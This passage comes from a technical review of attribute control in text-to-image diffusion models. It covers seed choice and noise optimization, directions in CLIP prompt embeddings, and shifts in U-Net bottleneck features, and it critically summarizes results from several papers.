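Wang and colleagues trace these tendencies to an imperfection in training. Even the noisiest arrays on which Stable Diffusion trains contain a little of the picture:

x_T = 0.068 · x_0 + 0.998 · n

The network learns to use this trace. When it later starts from pure noise, it treats chance patterns in the noise as if they were this trace. This may well explain why brightness and color follow the noise so closely, but it can't be the whole explanation. The initial noise must matter with any deterministic sampler, and it does matter in the face model of Chen and colleagues, where the trace is about ten times weaker, and in FLUX.1, which trains on a blend that contains no picture at all at t = 1.

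The influence of the seed is easiest to demonstrate in an image's **layout**. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) generated 512 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, one for each combination of eight seeds, eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds. Every prompt asked for four objects. For each seed, they averaged the cross-attention maps of the object's word, which show where that word influences the image. The areas where its influence was concentrated differed from seed to seed.

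These preferences affect how often the model draws the right number of objects. Li and colleagues generated 480 images with each of five seeds, again asking for four objects, and had a vision-language model count the objects in each image. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. Differences this large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 tries. For kinds of object not in this test, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

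The images suggest that some seeds are more accurate because they favor layouts with room for both objects, rather than because they encode the number two. With prompts for two objects, seed 50 tended to place them side by side along a diagonal, and 14 of 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into a small area, and only 3 of 16 were correct.

**Object identity** depends mainly on the prompt, but the noise affects which part of the picture becomes which object. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising*, Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) divided Stable Diffusion's 64 × 64 noise arrays into 256 blocks of 4 × 4. They ran a single denoising step with a prompt such as "a dog and a cat" and recorded how strongly each block attended to each word. They call a block that strongly favors "dog" over "cat" a winning ticket for a dog. They needed two objects in the prompt because,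 with "a dog" alone, the high-scoring blocks were good at becoming foreground in general rather than a dog in particular.

Next they built new noise arrays. To put a dog on the left, they filled the left of the array with winning tickets for dogs, taken from many different noises and placed in random order. They tested this on 6,000 captions of real photographs, using the objects' positions in the photographs as targets. They counted a success if an object detector found the right object with enough overlap with its target.

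| Size of object | Ordinary noise | Noise built from winning tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Medium | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| Large | 39.4% | 52.3% |
| All | 12.1% | 21.9% |

The tickets kept working in new positions, next to new neighbors and with new prompts such as "a running dog", so the tendency must come from the values within the block. Yet nearly four in five attempts failed. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to dogs. Half of the captions named a single object, and for those, blocks that attract any foreground object might do nearly as well. Mao and colleagues report success by object size but not by number of objects, which would have helped to distinguish a tendency to produce dogs from a tendency to produce any foreground object.

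**Fine attributes** vary in how closely they follow the noise. Wang and colleagues found that color, texture and sharpness follow it closely and are hard to specify in words. Some failures in Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest the same: when they chose tickets only by the name of the object, a dog or a bus sometimes came out in a color that contradicted the prompt. Smiling, by contrast, is only weakly predictable from the noise. Black hair, which is both a color and a large dark area, partly fits this pattern. Among high-confidence faces, a probe predicted it with 90% accuracy after 10 of the 100 denoising steps, compared with 40 steps for smiling and 55 for a slightly open mouth. At lower confidence the order was different, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no general order from coarse attributes to fine ones.

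### Choosing a better noise

The simplest form of control is to draw many noises and keep a good one. NoiseQuery, the method that Wang and colleagues built on their empty-prompt experiment, does this with a library:

1. Draw 100,000 noises and generate a picture from each with an empty prompt.
2. Record features of each picture, such as its average color, its texture and its CLIP embedding. (CLIP is a model that measures how well images and texts match.)
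3. When a user asks for something, find the noise whose picture has the closest features, and start from it with the user's prompt.

The search takes about 0.002 seconds per prompt. It raised the average CLIP score from 30.90 to 31.41 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of difficult prompts. In another test, enlarging the library from 500 noises to 100,000 raised the score only from 31.51 to 31.74. Wang and colleagues also show convincing examples of control over color, texture and sharpness, but say the method can't follow something as exact as an outline drawing.

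Li and colleagues looked for seeds that work well for a whole type of prompt. They tested 100 seeds by generating 30,000 images, picked the best three for each requested number of objects, and used those seeds for prompts with new objects and backgrounds. They also fine-tuned the model on images from the best seeds, so that users could go back to random seeds. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the right number of objects.

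| Objects requested | Random seeds | Best seeds | Random seeds after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| All | 37.5% | 43.0% | 48.5% |

Each row except the last is based on 120 prompts, so the drop from 75.0% to 73.3% is a difference of two images. The gains from choosing seeds come almost entirely from prompts for three or four objects. For positions such as "on top of" or "on the left of", the best seeds raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.4%. PixArt-α improved by similar amounts on object counts and by less on positions.

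The fine-tuning changed only the layers that compute queries and keys, which govern where each word has influence. Fine-tuning on images from random seeds helped less, reaching 41.8% overall. Fine-tuning can thus teach the model to produce good arrangements from almost any noise, when previously they depended on a lucky seed. This is a reason not to treat layout as an inherent property of the noise.

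### Changing the noise

Optimizing the initial noise can achieve more than choosing it, but takes longer. ReNO, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, repeatedly adjusts the noise so that the finished image scores higher on models of human preference. With SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one or two steps, it raised one such score from 25.23 to 32.48, while NoiseQuery reached 25.66, but it took 23.56 seconds per image instead of 0.07. The comparison somewhat favors ReNO because it optimizes scores of this kind directly. ReNO is also impractical for models that need many steps, because each adjustment requires calculating the effect of a change in the noise through every step.

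Initial noise can also contain a deliberate trace of the desired image. In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first optimize an image until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt. The result has the right content but looks unnatural, so they refine it with the diffusion model and then use the forward process to add noise up to the final level. They state that the resulting x_T still has a standard Gaussian distribution. This can't be exactly true, because for a given prompt the trace of the refined image shifts the mean of the noise, and only this shift carries the content. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, the trace has 7% strength, the same as the trace the network learned to use in training. If the schedule ended in pure noise, no trace would remain and the method would have no effect.

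Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, make a smaller change, which they call prompt-residual seed shaping. They run the network twice on the initial noise, with and without the prompt, and take the difference between its two noise estimates:

g = e(x_T, prompt) − e(x_T, no prompt)

The method removes the part of g that points along x_T, scales the remainder to a fixed length, adds it to x_T, and shrinks the sum back to the original length of x_T. This changes x_T only slightly. A Gaussian array of 16,384 numbers has a length of about 128, so adding a perpendicular step of length 6 turns it by less than three degrees. On FLUX, with 48 prompts and eight seeds each, the average preference score rose from 10.466 to 10.667, and the 20th-percentile score rose from 8.613 to 8.897. In example images, stepping in a random direction or along the difference for an unrelated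 prompt did not reliably help.

Classifier-free guidance uses the same difference g, so the method amounts to adding a little guidance before the first step. The method works because the network has learned to associate prompts with image attributes, so its success doesn't show that the original noise contained the requested attribute.

### Directions in partly denoised states

Research on GANs found vectors that create a smile or change an age when added to almost any latent vector. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, looked for something similar in the noisy states x_t. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, scaled by a singular value. The team decomposed each channel of x_t this way, changed individual singular values,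 and ran the remaining sampling steps.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changes made with 70% to 80% of the steps left altered gender, pose or background. Later changes altered details such as the texture of a belt. In a face model, gender and age changed with about half of the steps left, and makeup and face shape changed after that. The timing of a change also strongly influences what it affects in the stochastic samplers of Emmerling and colleagues.

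However, these patterns cannot be reused as directions, because the attribute a pattern affects varies from image to image, seemingly at random. When Wang and colleagues took the pattern responsible for an attribute in one state and put it into another, the attribute did not transfer. The results also reveal little about the initial noise. The singular vectors of a purely random matrix point in random directions, so the decomposition finds no image structure before denoising begins.

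Wang and colleagues needed the prompt to make reliable edits. They generate one picture from a prompt such as "a photo of a male person" and another from "a photo of a young male person". They then combine the 32 strongest patterns of the first picture at an early step with the 32 strongest of the second at a later step, using strengths set by a small trained network. Denoising continues from this edited state instead of the original one. The new attribute therefore comes from a state that the second prompt has already shaped. The edits also vary in how much they change the picture. For "female", a standard measure of visual difference from the original was 0.33, compared with 0.07 for an earlier method that uses the network's bottleneck features. For "old", it was 0.11 compared with 0.18.

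### Is the noise semantically unorganized?

Even if no direction in the noise reliably adds a smile, the noise may still have some semantic organization. Diffusion autoencoders, which Preechakul and colleagues introduced in 2021, seem to be evidence against this. In these models, an encoder compresses a photograph into a separate vector, which the denoising network receives at every step along with x_t. With the vector fixed, a new x_T changes only small details, such as individual strands of hair. The vector carries the attributes and has directions for smiling and age.

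But this division between the noise and the other inputs comes from the model's design, because the noise determines whatever the other inputs don't specify. When the semantic vector already specifies the face, the noise determines only the details. A prompt such as "four apples" doesn't specify the arrangement, so the noise determines it. The face model of Chen and colleagues has no other input, so the noise determines everything, including the smile.

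Yan and colleagues offer a geometric account of how the noise can do this and still look unorganized. They combine the sampler, which turns noise into an image, with a feature extractor such as CLIP, which turns the image into a description of its content. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the combined map. A small change u to the noise changes the content by about J·u, so any direction with J·u = 0 leaves the content unchanged to first order. They assume that J has low rank, so that nearly all directions have almost no effect on content and a small set of sensitive ones accounts for the differences between seeds.

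Much of this follows from counting dimensions. If the noise has 16,384 numbers and the description has 768, at least 15,616 independent directions in the noise must have no effect on the description, whatever the model has learned. A random change to the noise will still almost always affect the description. If 768 directions are sensitive, about a fifth of the length of a random step lies along them, which is why two random seeds can give such different pictures.

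Yan and colleagues' experiments don't establish how few directions are sensitive. In one check, they measured the response to six random directions and found that all six contributed, with an effective rank of about 5.4 out of a possible 6. The result would look much the same with fifty sensitive directions or five thousand, and they caution against reading it as an estimate of the full rank. In another check, at least 96% of the prompt difference g (measured by squared length) lay within the set of directions they had estimated to be sensitive. But they built that set from 33 directions that included g, which made a high figure likely. More convincingly, in all six models they tested, moving the noise along g changed the output's content about two to two and a half times as much as moving it along an average random direction. So some directions in the noise do matter more than others, though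 g has to be recomputed for each noise and prompt.

The probe results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the initial noise has no organization a simple predictor could use. A linear method identified most digits from the noise, and a probe was right about clear smiles three times out of four. A weaker claim remains plausible, that the organization is too entangled for clean editing. None of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would be to fit a linear classifier for smiling to the initial noise, move new noises along the classifier's direction while keeping their length fixed, and check whether the faces begin to smile without turning into other people.

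## Attribute directions in the prompt embedding

Adding "smiling" to a prompt changes the prompt embedding and usually makes the generated face smile. But words give only coarse control. No series of phrases leads evenly from "person" to "old person", and one extra word can turn the subject into someone else even when the initial noise is fixed. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the embedding that change one attribute gradually and, unlike the patterns in the noisy states, work on many different images.

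### What the embedding contains

The early versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with the text half of CLIP, which produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, whatever the length of the prompt. For "A photo of dog", position 0 holds a start token, positions 1 to 4 hold the words, position 5 holds an end token, and the other 71 positions hold padding. Later models have longer vectors. For example, Stable Diffusion XL joins the outputs of two CLIP encoders into vectors of 2,048 numbers.

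*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how context enters these vectors. The encoder looks up a fixed vector for each token and passes the list through a transformer. A causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. In "a red car", the vector for "car" can therefore include the color, but the vector for "red" can't include anything about the car. Nothing precedes the start token, so its vector is the same in every prompt. The end and padding tokens come after the words, and the encoder doesn't mask the padding, so their vectors can include information from the whole prompt.

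Yu and colleagues tested which vectors carry the prompt's content by masking some of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generating images from the rest. The dog in the prompt still appeared when any single word was masked, and even when positions 1 to 5 were masked, which left only the start vector and the padding. It disappeared when the mask extended to position 11, but not when positions 40 to 76 were masked. The content is thus strongest in the words and the first few padding vectors. The start vector was also necessary, although it contains nothing about the prompt, perhaps because the U-Net was always trained with the same vector in that position.

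Since several vectors carry the same content, removing one is a poor test of whether the model uses that vector. Masking the "dog" vector left a dog in the image, but replacing it with the "cat" vector from "A photo of cat" produced a cat with the same layout and background, even though the padding still came from the dog prompt. Padding seems to be able to supply the content of a missing word, but it seems to have less influence than a word that is present.

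Yu and colleagues also replaced a prompt's padding with the padding of a style description. The image took on the style but kept its composition, and they conclude that the words hold content and the padding holds style. The division can't be strict, because the padding alone could produce a dog. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports a looser division in FLUX. Images made with the prompt's padding vectors as the only informative input resembled the prompt more than images made from blank padding did. Most of the meaning was in the words, but the padding supplied visual features that were often missing when the image model received only the word vectors.

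### How meaning builds up inside the encoder

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) visualized the encoder's intermediate steps. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalization, and generated a picture from the result with the image model. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses the language model T5. People and a vision-language model answered roughly 66,000 questions about what the pictures showed.

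In DeepFloyd IF, simple prompts produced correct pictures at much earlier layers than complex ones:

| Prompt | Layers where correct pictures emerge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4–16 | "A cow", layer 8 |
| One object with a color | 16–20 | "A yellow dolphin", layer 16 |
| Two objects with colors | 20–24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", layer 24 |

Early layers often contained the right concepts without the right relations between them, which Toker and colleagues call a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. The order in which concepts emerged depended on the encoder. With T5, both colors often appeared before both objects, while with CLIP the objects came first. When a prompt had two nouns, the one earlier in the sentence tended to emerge first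 with CLIP, and the one higher in the grammatical structure with T5.

Specific knowledge also appeared in later layers. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared by about layer 8, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared near the final layer. With T5, the images for a rare animal often showed a generic animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful image was usually already close to the final animal. For celebrities, a human figure appeared first, and a recognizable face appeared only in the last layers.

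These results describe prompts that ended in correct pictures. About 80% of the simple prompts that failed had produced a correct picture at an earlier layer, so the encoder had lost or overwritten correct information. Other prompts failed at every layer. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was always black, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

The method has an advantage over a trained probe because the image model itself interprets the vectors. However, the image model learned to interpret only the last layer. If a concept is missing from the picture at layer 8, that layer may still contain it in a form the image model can't use, so the layer numbers are best taken as upper limits on where concepts first appear.

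### The difference between two prompts

The simplest direction is the embedding of a prompt with the attribute minus the embedding of a prompt without it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested how far this difference can change an attribute without changing the rest of the picture. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a deterministic sampler and fixed noise. Using the embedding of "a photo of person with smile" at every step produced a smile, but on a different person from the one generated with "a photo of person". They got a smile on the same person by using the embedding of "a photo of person" for the first 30% of the steps and the smile embedding for the remaining 70%.

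The best moment to switch depends on the attribute. Switching after 20% of the steps worked for turning a church to red brick, but a Renaissance style needed a switch after 10%. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the switch with a separate weight for each step:

c_t = c0 + λ_t · (c1 − c0)

With 50 steps, there are only 50 weights to learn, and the image model itself doesn't change. The training objective rewards a change in the picture that matches the change in the text, as measured by CLIP, and penalizes other visible changes. Weights learned on five images also worked on new images. The weights learned from three different images were very similar for smiles (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.94) and less similar for tanned skin (0.63 to 0.79).

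Wu and colleagues compared the method with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. Eleven people judged eight kinds of edit, each on 20 photographs. They generally preferred the blended embeddings for six of the eight, including all four edits to churches, and preferred DiffusionCLIP for turning faces into sketches or Pixar characters. The blend could also change weather, age and facial expression. It failed on small details such as hats, earrings, hair color and cake toppings, where it also changed the person's identity or the style of the cake.

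This is good evidence that an embedding difference can control an attribute. But the direction alone does not separate the smile from the person's identity. The early steps determine that identity, and the method preserves it by leaving the new prompt out of most of them.

### Directions for one subject

A difference between whole embeddings affects everyone in the picture. To make one person older and leave another alone, an editor can take the difference at the subject's token only:

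Δe = e("old person") at "person" − e("young person") at "person"

The editor averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds α · Δe to the vector for "woman" in a prompt such as "a woman standing next to a man". Cross-attention applies the change mainly to the woman, so the man changes little. This method works only for attributes named before the noun, because the causal mask prevents a token's vector from including information from later words. In "a person wearing a colorful outfit", the outfit comes after "person", so the difference at that token is zero.

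Raw differences also bring unwanted changes. A direction for the price of a car, for example, can turn the car to face the other way. Training the direction through the image model reduces such side effects:

1. Generate an image from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a person", and stop at a random step.
2. Have the network predict the clean image three times, with the neutral prompt, with "old" added and with "young" added.
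3. Set the target to P_neutral + α · (P_old − P_young), where each P is one of these predictions.
4. Adjust Δe so that the neutral prompt, with α · Δe added at "person", leads to the target.

During training, α varies between −5 and 5 so that the direction works at many strengths. In Stable Diffusion XL, scales from −2 to 2 give graded changes in age, makeup and other attributes. Trained directions strengthen an attribute about as well as raw differences do, and weaken it with less change to the rest of the image. They also work for nouns absent from training, such as "doctor" or "firefighter".

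Two people in one scene can receive different directions, or the same direction at different strengths, but making a woman look older tends to make her companion look slightly older too. Applying the direction only after the first 10 of 50 steps preserves more of the scene, for the same reason that Wu and colleagues' late switch preserved the person.

### Singular vectors of a single prompt

Yu and colleagues looked for directions without specifying an attribute. They arranged a prompt's vectors as the rows of a matrix e and applied singular value decomposition:

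e = U Σ Vᵀ

For a column v of V, the edited embedding is e + P(e · v), and for a row u from U, it is e + P(u · e), where P expands the product to the size of e. Yu and colleagues give no fixed scale. For the prompt "A photo of car", the first right singular vector changed the car from an outdated model to a sports car. They say that almost all of the singular vectors have a meaning.

The evidence is a handful of example images, and the formula gives some reason for doubt. The product e · v contains one number per token. If P repeats that number, as seems likely, the edit adds the same amount to all 768 coordinates of a token. Every right singular vector then shifts each token along the same line, and the edits differ only in how far each token moves. Yu and colleagues don't compare their directions with random ones, so the examples can't show that the decomposition matters.

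### A learned slider token

A direction can also enter before the text encoder mixes the tokens. Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, learn a vector S* for a new token, multiply it by α, and append it to the prompt. Training keeps the text encoder and the image model fixed. It adjusts S* so that the noise estimate for the extended prompt approaches

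e(x_t, c) + α · η · Σ_p [e(x_t, c₊, p) − e(x_t, c₋, p)]

Here e is the noise estimate, c is the original concept, and c₊ and c₋ describe more and less of the attribute. The sum runs over properties p that should stay the same, such as race or gender, and η is a fixed strength. Requiring the same change across these groups makes the token less likely to change the group too. Because αS* passes through the whole encoder, doubling α doesn't necessarily double the change in the prompt embedding.

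Sridhar and Vasconcelos trained with α between 0 and 3, and training took about half an hour per concept. On 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, the token raised the average CLIP score from 28.90 to 30.00, while a LoRA slider gave 28.52. The token takes up about 3 kilobytes, compared with 8,922 for the LoRA. Several tokens can go into one prompt. In one example, they made a person older, smiling, chubby, curly-haired, long-haired and muscular in turn.

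The CLIP score is a limited measure of success here because it rises when the picture matches the text better but doesn't measure whether the attribute changed evenly or the person stayed the same. At high α, the token for curly hair noticeably changed the subject's pose, while the token for age changed the background only slightly.

### Directions from the image model's own gradients

All of these methods except the singular vectors start from an attribute that someone has named. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, start from the differences among images that share a prompt. For a concept such as "dog", they generate 10,000 images from "A picture of dog" and collect 10,000 gradients as follows:

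1. Pick two of the images, i and j.
2. Add noise to image i, up to the highest level.
3. Have the network predict the clean image from the result, with the original prompt.
4. Measure the squared difference between this prediction and image j.
5. Calculate how a small change to the vector for "dog" would affect that difference.

The gradient has the form

g = 2 Jᵀ (P_t − x_0^(j))

where P_t is the predicted clean image, x_0^(j) is image j, and J is the matrix of derivatives of P_t with respect to the token's vector. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the difference that a small change to the token cannot produce. If the token has no influence over the position of a tree in the background, the tree contributes nothing to g.

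A single gradient usually mixes several changes, so Skierś and colleagues decompose the whole collection. They use either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each gradient from a few of them. They then edit the token's vector by

e′ = e + λd

where d is one direction or a mixture of three. In most experiments λ is 40, or 60 for "person". (The scales of different methods aren't comparable, because their directions have different lengths.)

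They first checked the method on a small model that draws squares, triangles and circles, which have three, four and six adjustable attributes respectively. The gradients indicated the correct number of dimensions for squares and triangles, but eight for circles. The directions recovered for the circle covered 97% of the correct ones but included two extra. When they moved the input along these two, the picture changed six to nine times as much as along random directions. The model had apparently learned to respond to inputs that had no meaning in its training data, and the method had detected this.

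For large models the correct answer is unknown, so they compared the directions with random ones of equal length in a fast, distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL. The numbers are average perceptual distances between the pictures before and after an edit:

| Concept | Random direction | Discovered direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.068 | 0.230 |
| Dog | 0.073 | 0.223 |
| Car | 0.085 | 0.249 |
| Person | 0.091 | 0.261 |
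| Monster | 0.095 | 0.288 |

The discovered directions had about three times the effect of random ones. This probably understates the difference, because some of the random directions' effect may come from their overlap with the discovered ones. Principal component analysis kept between 65 and 95 directions per concept, out of 2,048 dimensions, and a random vector has about a fifth of its length in the subspace spanned by that many directions.

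A vision-language model rated what had changed in 300 pairs of edited images. With directions from the sparse autoencoder, changes in the intended concept averaged 4.79 out of 5 and changes in the background averaged 1.61. The model identified the intended concept as the main difference in 97.7% of pairs, compared with 94.0% for SliderSpace, an earlier method that finds its directions with CLIP. The sparse autoencoder method also found understandable directions in the transformer FLUX Schnell, including ones for a dog lying down and a person seen from behind.

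The number of attributes these directions represent is less clear. The sparse autoencoder used between 1,425 and 1,880 vectors per concept, about 20 times as many as principal component analysis kept, so many of the vectors must overlap. The directions are fairly stable, since two independent sets of 25,000 gradients shared about 93% of the space they covered. But Skierś and colleagues recommend using 30,000 gradients, three times the number in their main experiments, to keep spurious directions rare. Some directions have no visible effect, and others only add strange textures.

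### Where the directions break down

The most common problem is that attributes are entangled, so editing one can change others. This happens partly because the text encoder mixes a word's meaning with its context, and partly because the image model has learned which things tend to appear together. For example, making a woman in her apartment older may also change the sofa and plants, because the model has learned that people of different ages tend to have different homes. Editing a single token doesn't prevent this. Skierś and colleagues found that when a prompt has two subjects, a strong edit to one can also affect the other.

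**Abrupt changes** make a direction hard to use as a slider. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) found that equal steps in scale often produce unequal changes in the picture. An age slider may skip whole decades, and past some point a larger scale has no further effect. The method measures where the effect saturates and spaces the settings so that the visible steps are more even.

Skierś and colleagues, by contrast, found no sudden jump when they raised λ from 1 to 100 for "monster". The images grew more varied, slowly up to a λ of about 10 and faster after that, while their match with the prompt gradually declined. But these results are averages over 2,000 images at each setting, and an average can rise smoothly even if each image changes suddenly. In the one-number example of mouths, each noise changes sides at a different threshold value, so the share of smiles rises gradually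 as the threshold moves.

**Properties that are hard to put into words**, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, can't be defined by a pair of prompts. Sridhar and Vasconcelos use pairs of images instead. They train S* so that +αS* helps the network denoise the image with the property and −αS* helps it denoise the one without. ELROND finds directions without words or chosen pairs, but someone must then work out what each direction does by looking at its effects.

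### Does a direction reveal the image model or the text encoder?

CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its text embeddings contain a good deal of information about what old people or sports cars look like. A direction in these embeddings may therefore reflect how the text encoder organizes attributes and show little about the image model. This objection applies most clearly to raw differences between prompt embeddings and to singular vectors, since both come from the encoder alone.

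In Prompt Sliders, tokens that Sridhar and Vasconcelos trained on Stable Diffusion XL worked just as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an average CLIP score of 23.97, compared with 23.93 for tokens trained on 1.5 itself. The two image models have different weights but share a text encoder. Much of a token's meaning must therefore come from the encoder, or from what both image models learned about its output.

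Skierś and colleagues answer the objection by deriving their directions from the image model. Each gradient passes through the denoising network, and Jᵀ removes what the network would not respond to. They argue that a CLIP-based method could miss variations the image model can produce, or propose ones it can't.

They also present evidence that the two models organize images differently. They moved in equal steps from the embedding of "Person" to that of "Old person", generated an image at each step with fixed noise, and passed the images through CLIP. The person in the images aged smoothly, but the path through CLIP's image space was far from straight. Across 700 such paths between concepts, the straight-line distance from start to end averaged only 17% of the path's length.

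This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns CLIP's image encoder, while the objection is about the text encoder. The path may also reflect random variation more than a different organization. Consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, close to the value of about −0.5 expected if CLIP's output only jittered at random from one picture to the next.

The gradients are better evidence because they show that the image model responds to these directions, which an analysis of the encoder alone can't do. But the model learned to respond to vectors from the encoder, so its responses must partly reflect how the encoder organizes them. The directions are best understood as a property of both networks. The encoder determines how "old" differs from "young" in the embedding, and the image model's weights determine what that difference looks like on a particular face.

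### What the prompt leaves to the noise

When a prompt doesn't specify a dog's breed, the noise determines it, so no probe could read the breed from the embedding. ELROND collects its gradients from differences that the noise produces, and the resulting directions in the embedding can control some of them. An editor can therefore use the embedding to set a breed that the noise would otherwise determine.

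Distilled models need only a few steps to make an image, but different noises tend to give similar pictures. Skierś and colleagues added random mixtures of three directions to the prompts of one such model and compared its images with 10,000 from the original Stable Diffusion XL. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, fell from 50.25 to 25.13 for dogs and from 86.94 to 38.90 for people, but only from 103.95 to 99.63 for monsters. Directions from the original model worked slightly better.

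The edited embeddings restored much of the variety that the noise no longer provided. Editing the prompt embedding can therefore control attributes such as breed, even though the noise determines them in ordinary generation.

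## Bottleneck features of the U-Net

Unlike the prompt embedding, the bottleneck features h_t differ from picture to picture, so they could contain information about one particular face, such as whether it will smile. Kwon and colleagues used a face model in which h_t is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, for a total of 32,768, a sixth as many as in the finished picture. They found that adding the right vector to h_t makes a face smile, with no change to the weights.

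### Adding a smile

Kwon and colleagues call their method Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. It changes the DDIM step to

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

The predicted clean image P_t comes from a noise estimate made with the shifted features, while the direction term D_t comes from the ordinary estimate. To edit a photograph, the method works as follows:

1. Find an initial noise for the photograph by DDIM inversion.
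2. In the early steps, compute two noise estimates, one with Δh_t added to the bottleneck and one without, and combine them as in the formula.
3. Continue with ordinary DDIM steps.
4. In the last steps, add some fresh noise at each step, which sharpens fine detail.

The shift stops once P_t is within a fixed perceptual distance of the original photograph, because nearly all the visible attributes are in place by then. Larger changes need more steps. On a scale from 1,000 down to 0, the shift ended at step 513 for a smile, 446 for a Pixar cartoon and 321 for a Frida Kahlo self-portrait.

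A small network produces Δh_t from h_t and the step number. It is trained with the same kind of CLIP objective that Wu and colleagues used for their blending weights, here with the phrases "face" and "smiling face". Training requires 1,000 images and takes about 20 minutes on three GPUs.

### Does the edit need the asymmetry?

Kwon and colleagues left D_t alone because they expected a shift in both terms to cancel out. If the noise estimate changes by Δe in both terms, the next state changes by

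Δx_{t−1} = (√(1 − a_{t−1}) − √a_{t−1} · √(1 − a_t) / √a_t) · Δe

When a_t = 0.50 and a_{t−1} = 0.52, a unit change in the noise estimate moves the state by +0.693 through D_t and by −0.721 through P_t, for a net change of only −0.028. If the change is applied only to P_t, the state moves by the full −0.721. Kwon and colleagues present the near-cancellation as a theorem. They also checked it by adding random noise to both terms, which left the final image looking the same.

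Haas and colleagues nevertheless found that editing works without the asymmetry. The theorem is about a single step, and a sampler takes many. Dividing the DDIM step by √a_{t−1} shows how the small changes add up:

x_{t−1} / √a_{t−1} = x_t / √a_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) · e_t

Here s_t = √(1 − a_t) / √a_t is the ratio of noise to image, which falls to zero by the end of sampling. Suppose that from a_t = 0.50, where s_t = 1, every noise estimate changes by the same unit amount. The differences s_t − s_{t−1} sum to 1, so the finished picture moves by −1 whether the sampler takes 20 steps or 500, ignoring how the network responds to the changed states. Random noise was a poor test of this because random changes at successive steps point in different directions and mostly cancel, and the network can remove much of what remains.

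By the same formula, changing only P_t has exactly the effect of changing both terms by s_t / (s_t − s_{t−1}) times as much, which is about 25 times in the example. The asymmetry therefore amplifies the change, and does so more when the steps are smaller. Consistent with this, when Kwon and colleagues trained with 40 steps and then generated with 1,000, they had to divide each shift by 25 to get the same amount of smile.

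The equivalence is exact for the noise estimate but not for h_t. The second half of the U-Net is nonlinear, so a shift in h_t that is 25 times as large need not change the estimate 25 times as much. The asymmetry may therefore still be useful in practice, since it lets a small shift have a strong effect.

### The claimed properties of the space

Kwon and colleagues argue that the bottleneck features form a "semantic latent space" because shifts in them behave much like directions in a GAN.

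The first property is that one shift has the same effect on different images. A smile shift optimized on one photograph also produced smiles when added to others, whereas a shift in the noise estimate, optimized the same way, distorted the other photographs. This experiment shows that a fixed direction can work, which most of the paper's published edits can't show because the small network computes a new shift for each image. Averaging the shifts for 20 images gave almost the same results as using each image's own shift.

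Shifts can also be scaled and added together. Multiplying the smile shift by a larger number broadened the smile, and multiplying it by a negative number reduced it, although training had used only positive scales. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces with all three attributes.

The fourth claim is that the shift for an attribute is about the same at every step. Kwon and colleagues averaged the shifts over both images and editing steps, and the single vector still made faces look young. Pixar faces showed small differences, and their shifts moved farther from the average in later steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) starts from the view that semantic concepts vary across denoising steps and U-Net blocks. Both can be true because the edit depends mainly on the sum of the shifts, so a single vector only has to be right on average.

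Kwon and colleagues found that a random shift at the bottleneck, as large as the smile shift, left the picture realistic with only small changes, whereas the corresponding test on the noise estimate ruined it. But this robustness may have more to do with the rest of the network than with the meaning of the bottleneck features. A shift in h_t passes through the whole second half of the U-Net, which learned to produce plausible noise estimates, while a shift in the estimate changes the picture directly. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proves that the layers that shrink the grid also shrink independent random noise, but cautions that this doesn't prove that semantic information is concentrated at the bottleneck.

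The evidence for all these properties is mostly example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also had 80 people compare the quality of edits made by Asyrp and by DiffusionCLIP, a fine-tuning method. The table shows how often the participants preferred Asyrp.

| Edits | Image quality | Natural change of attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
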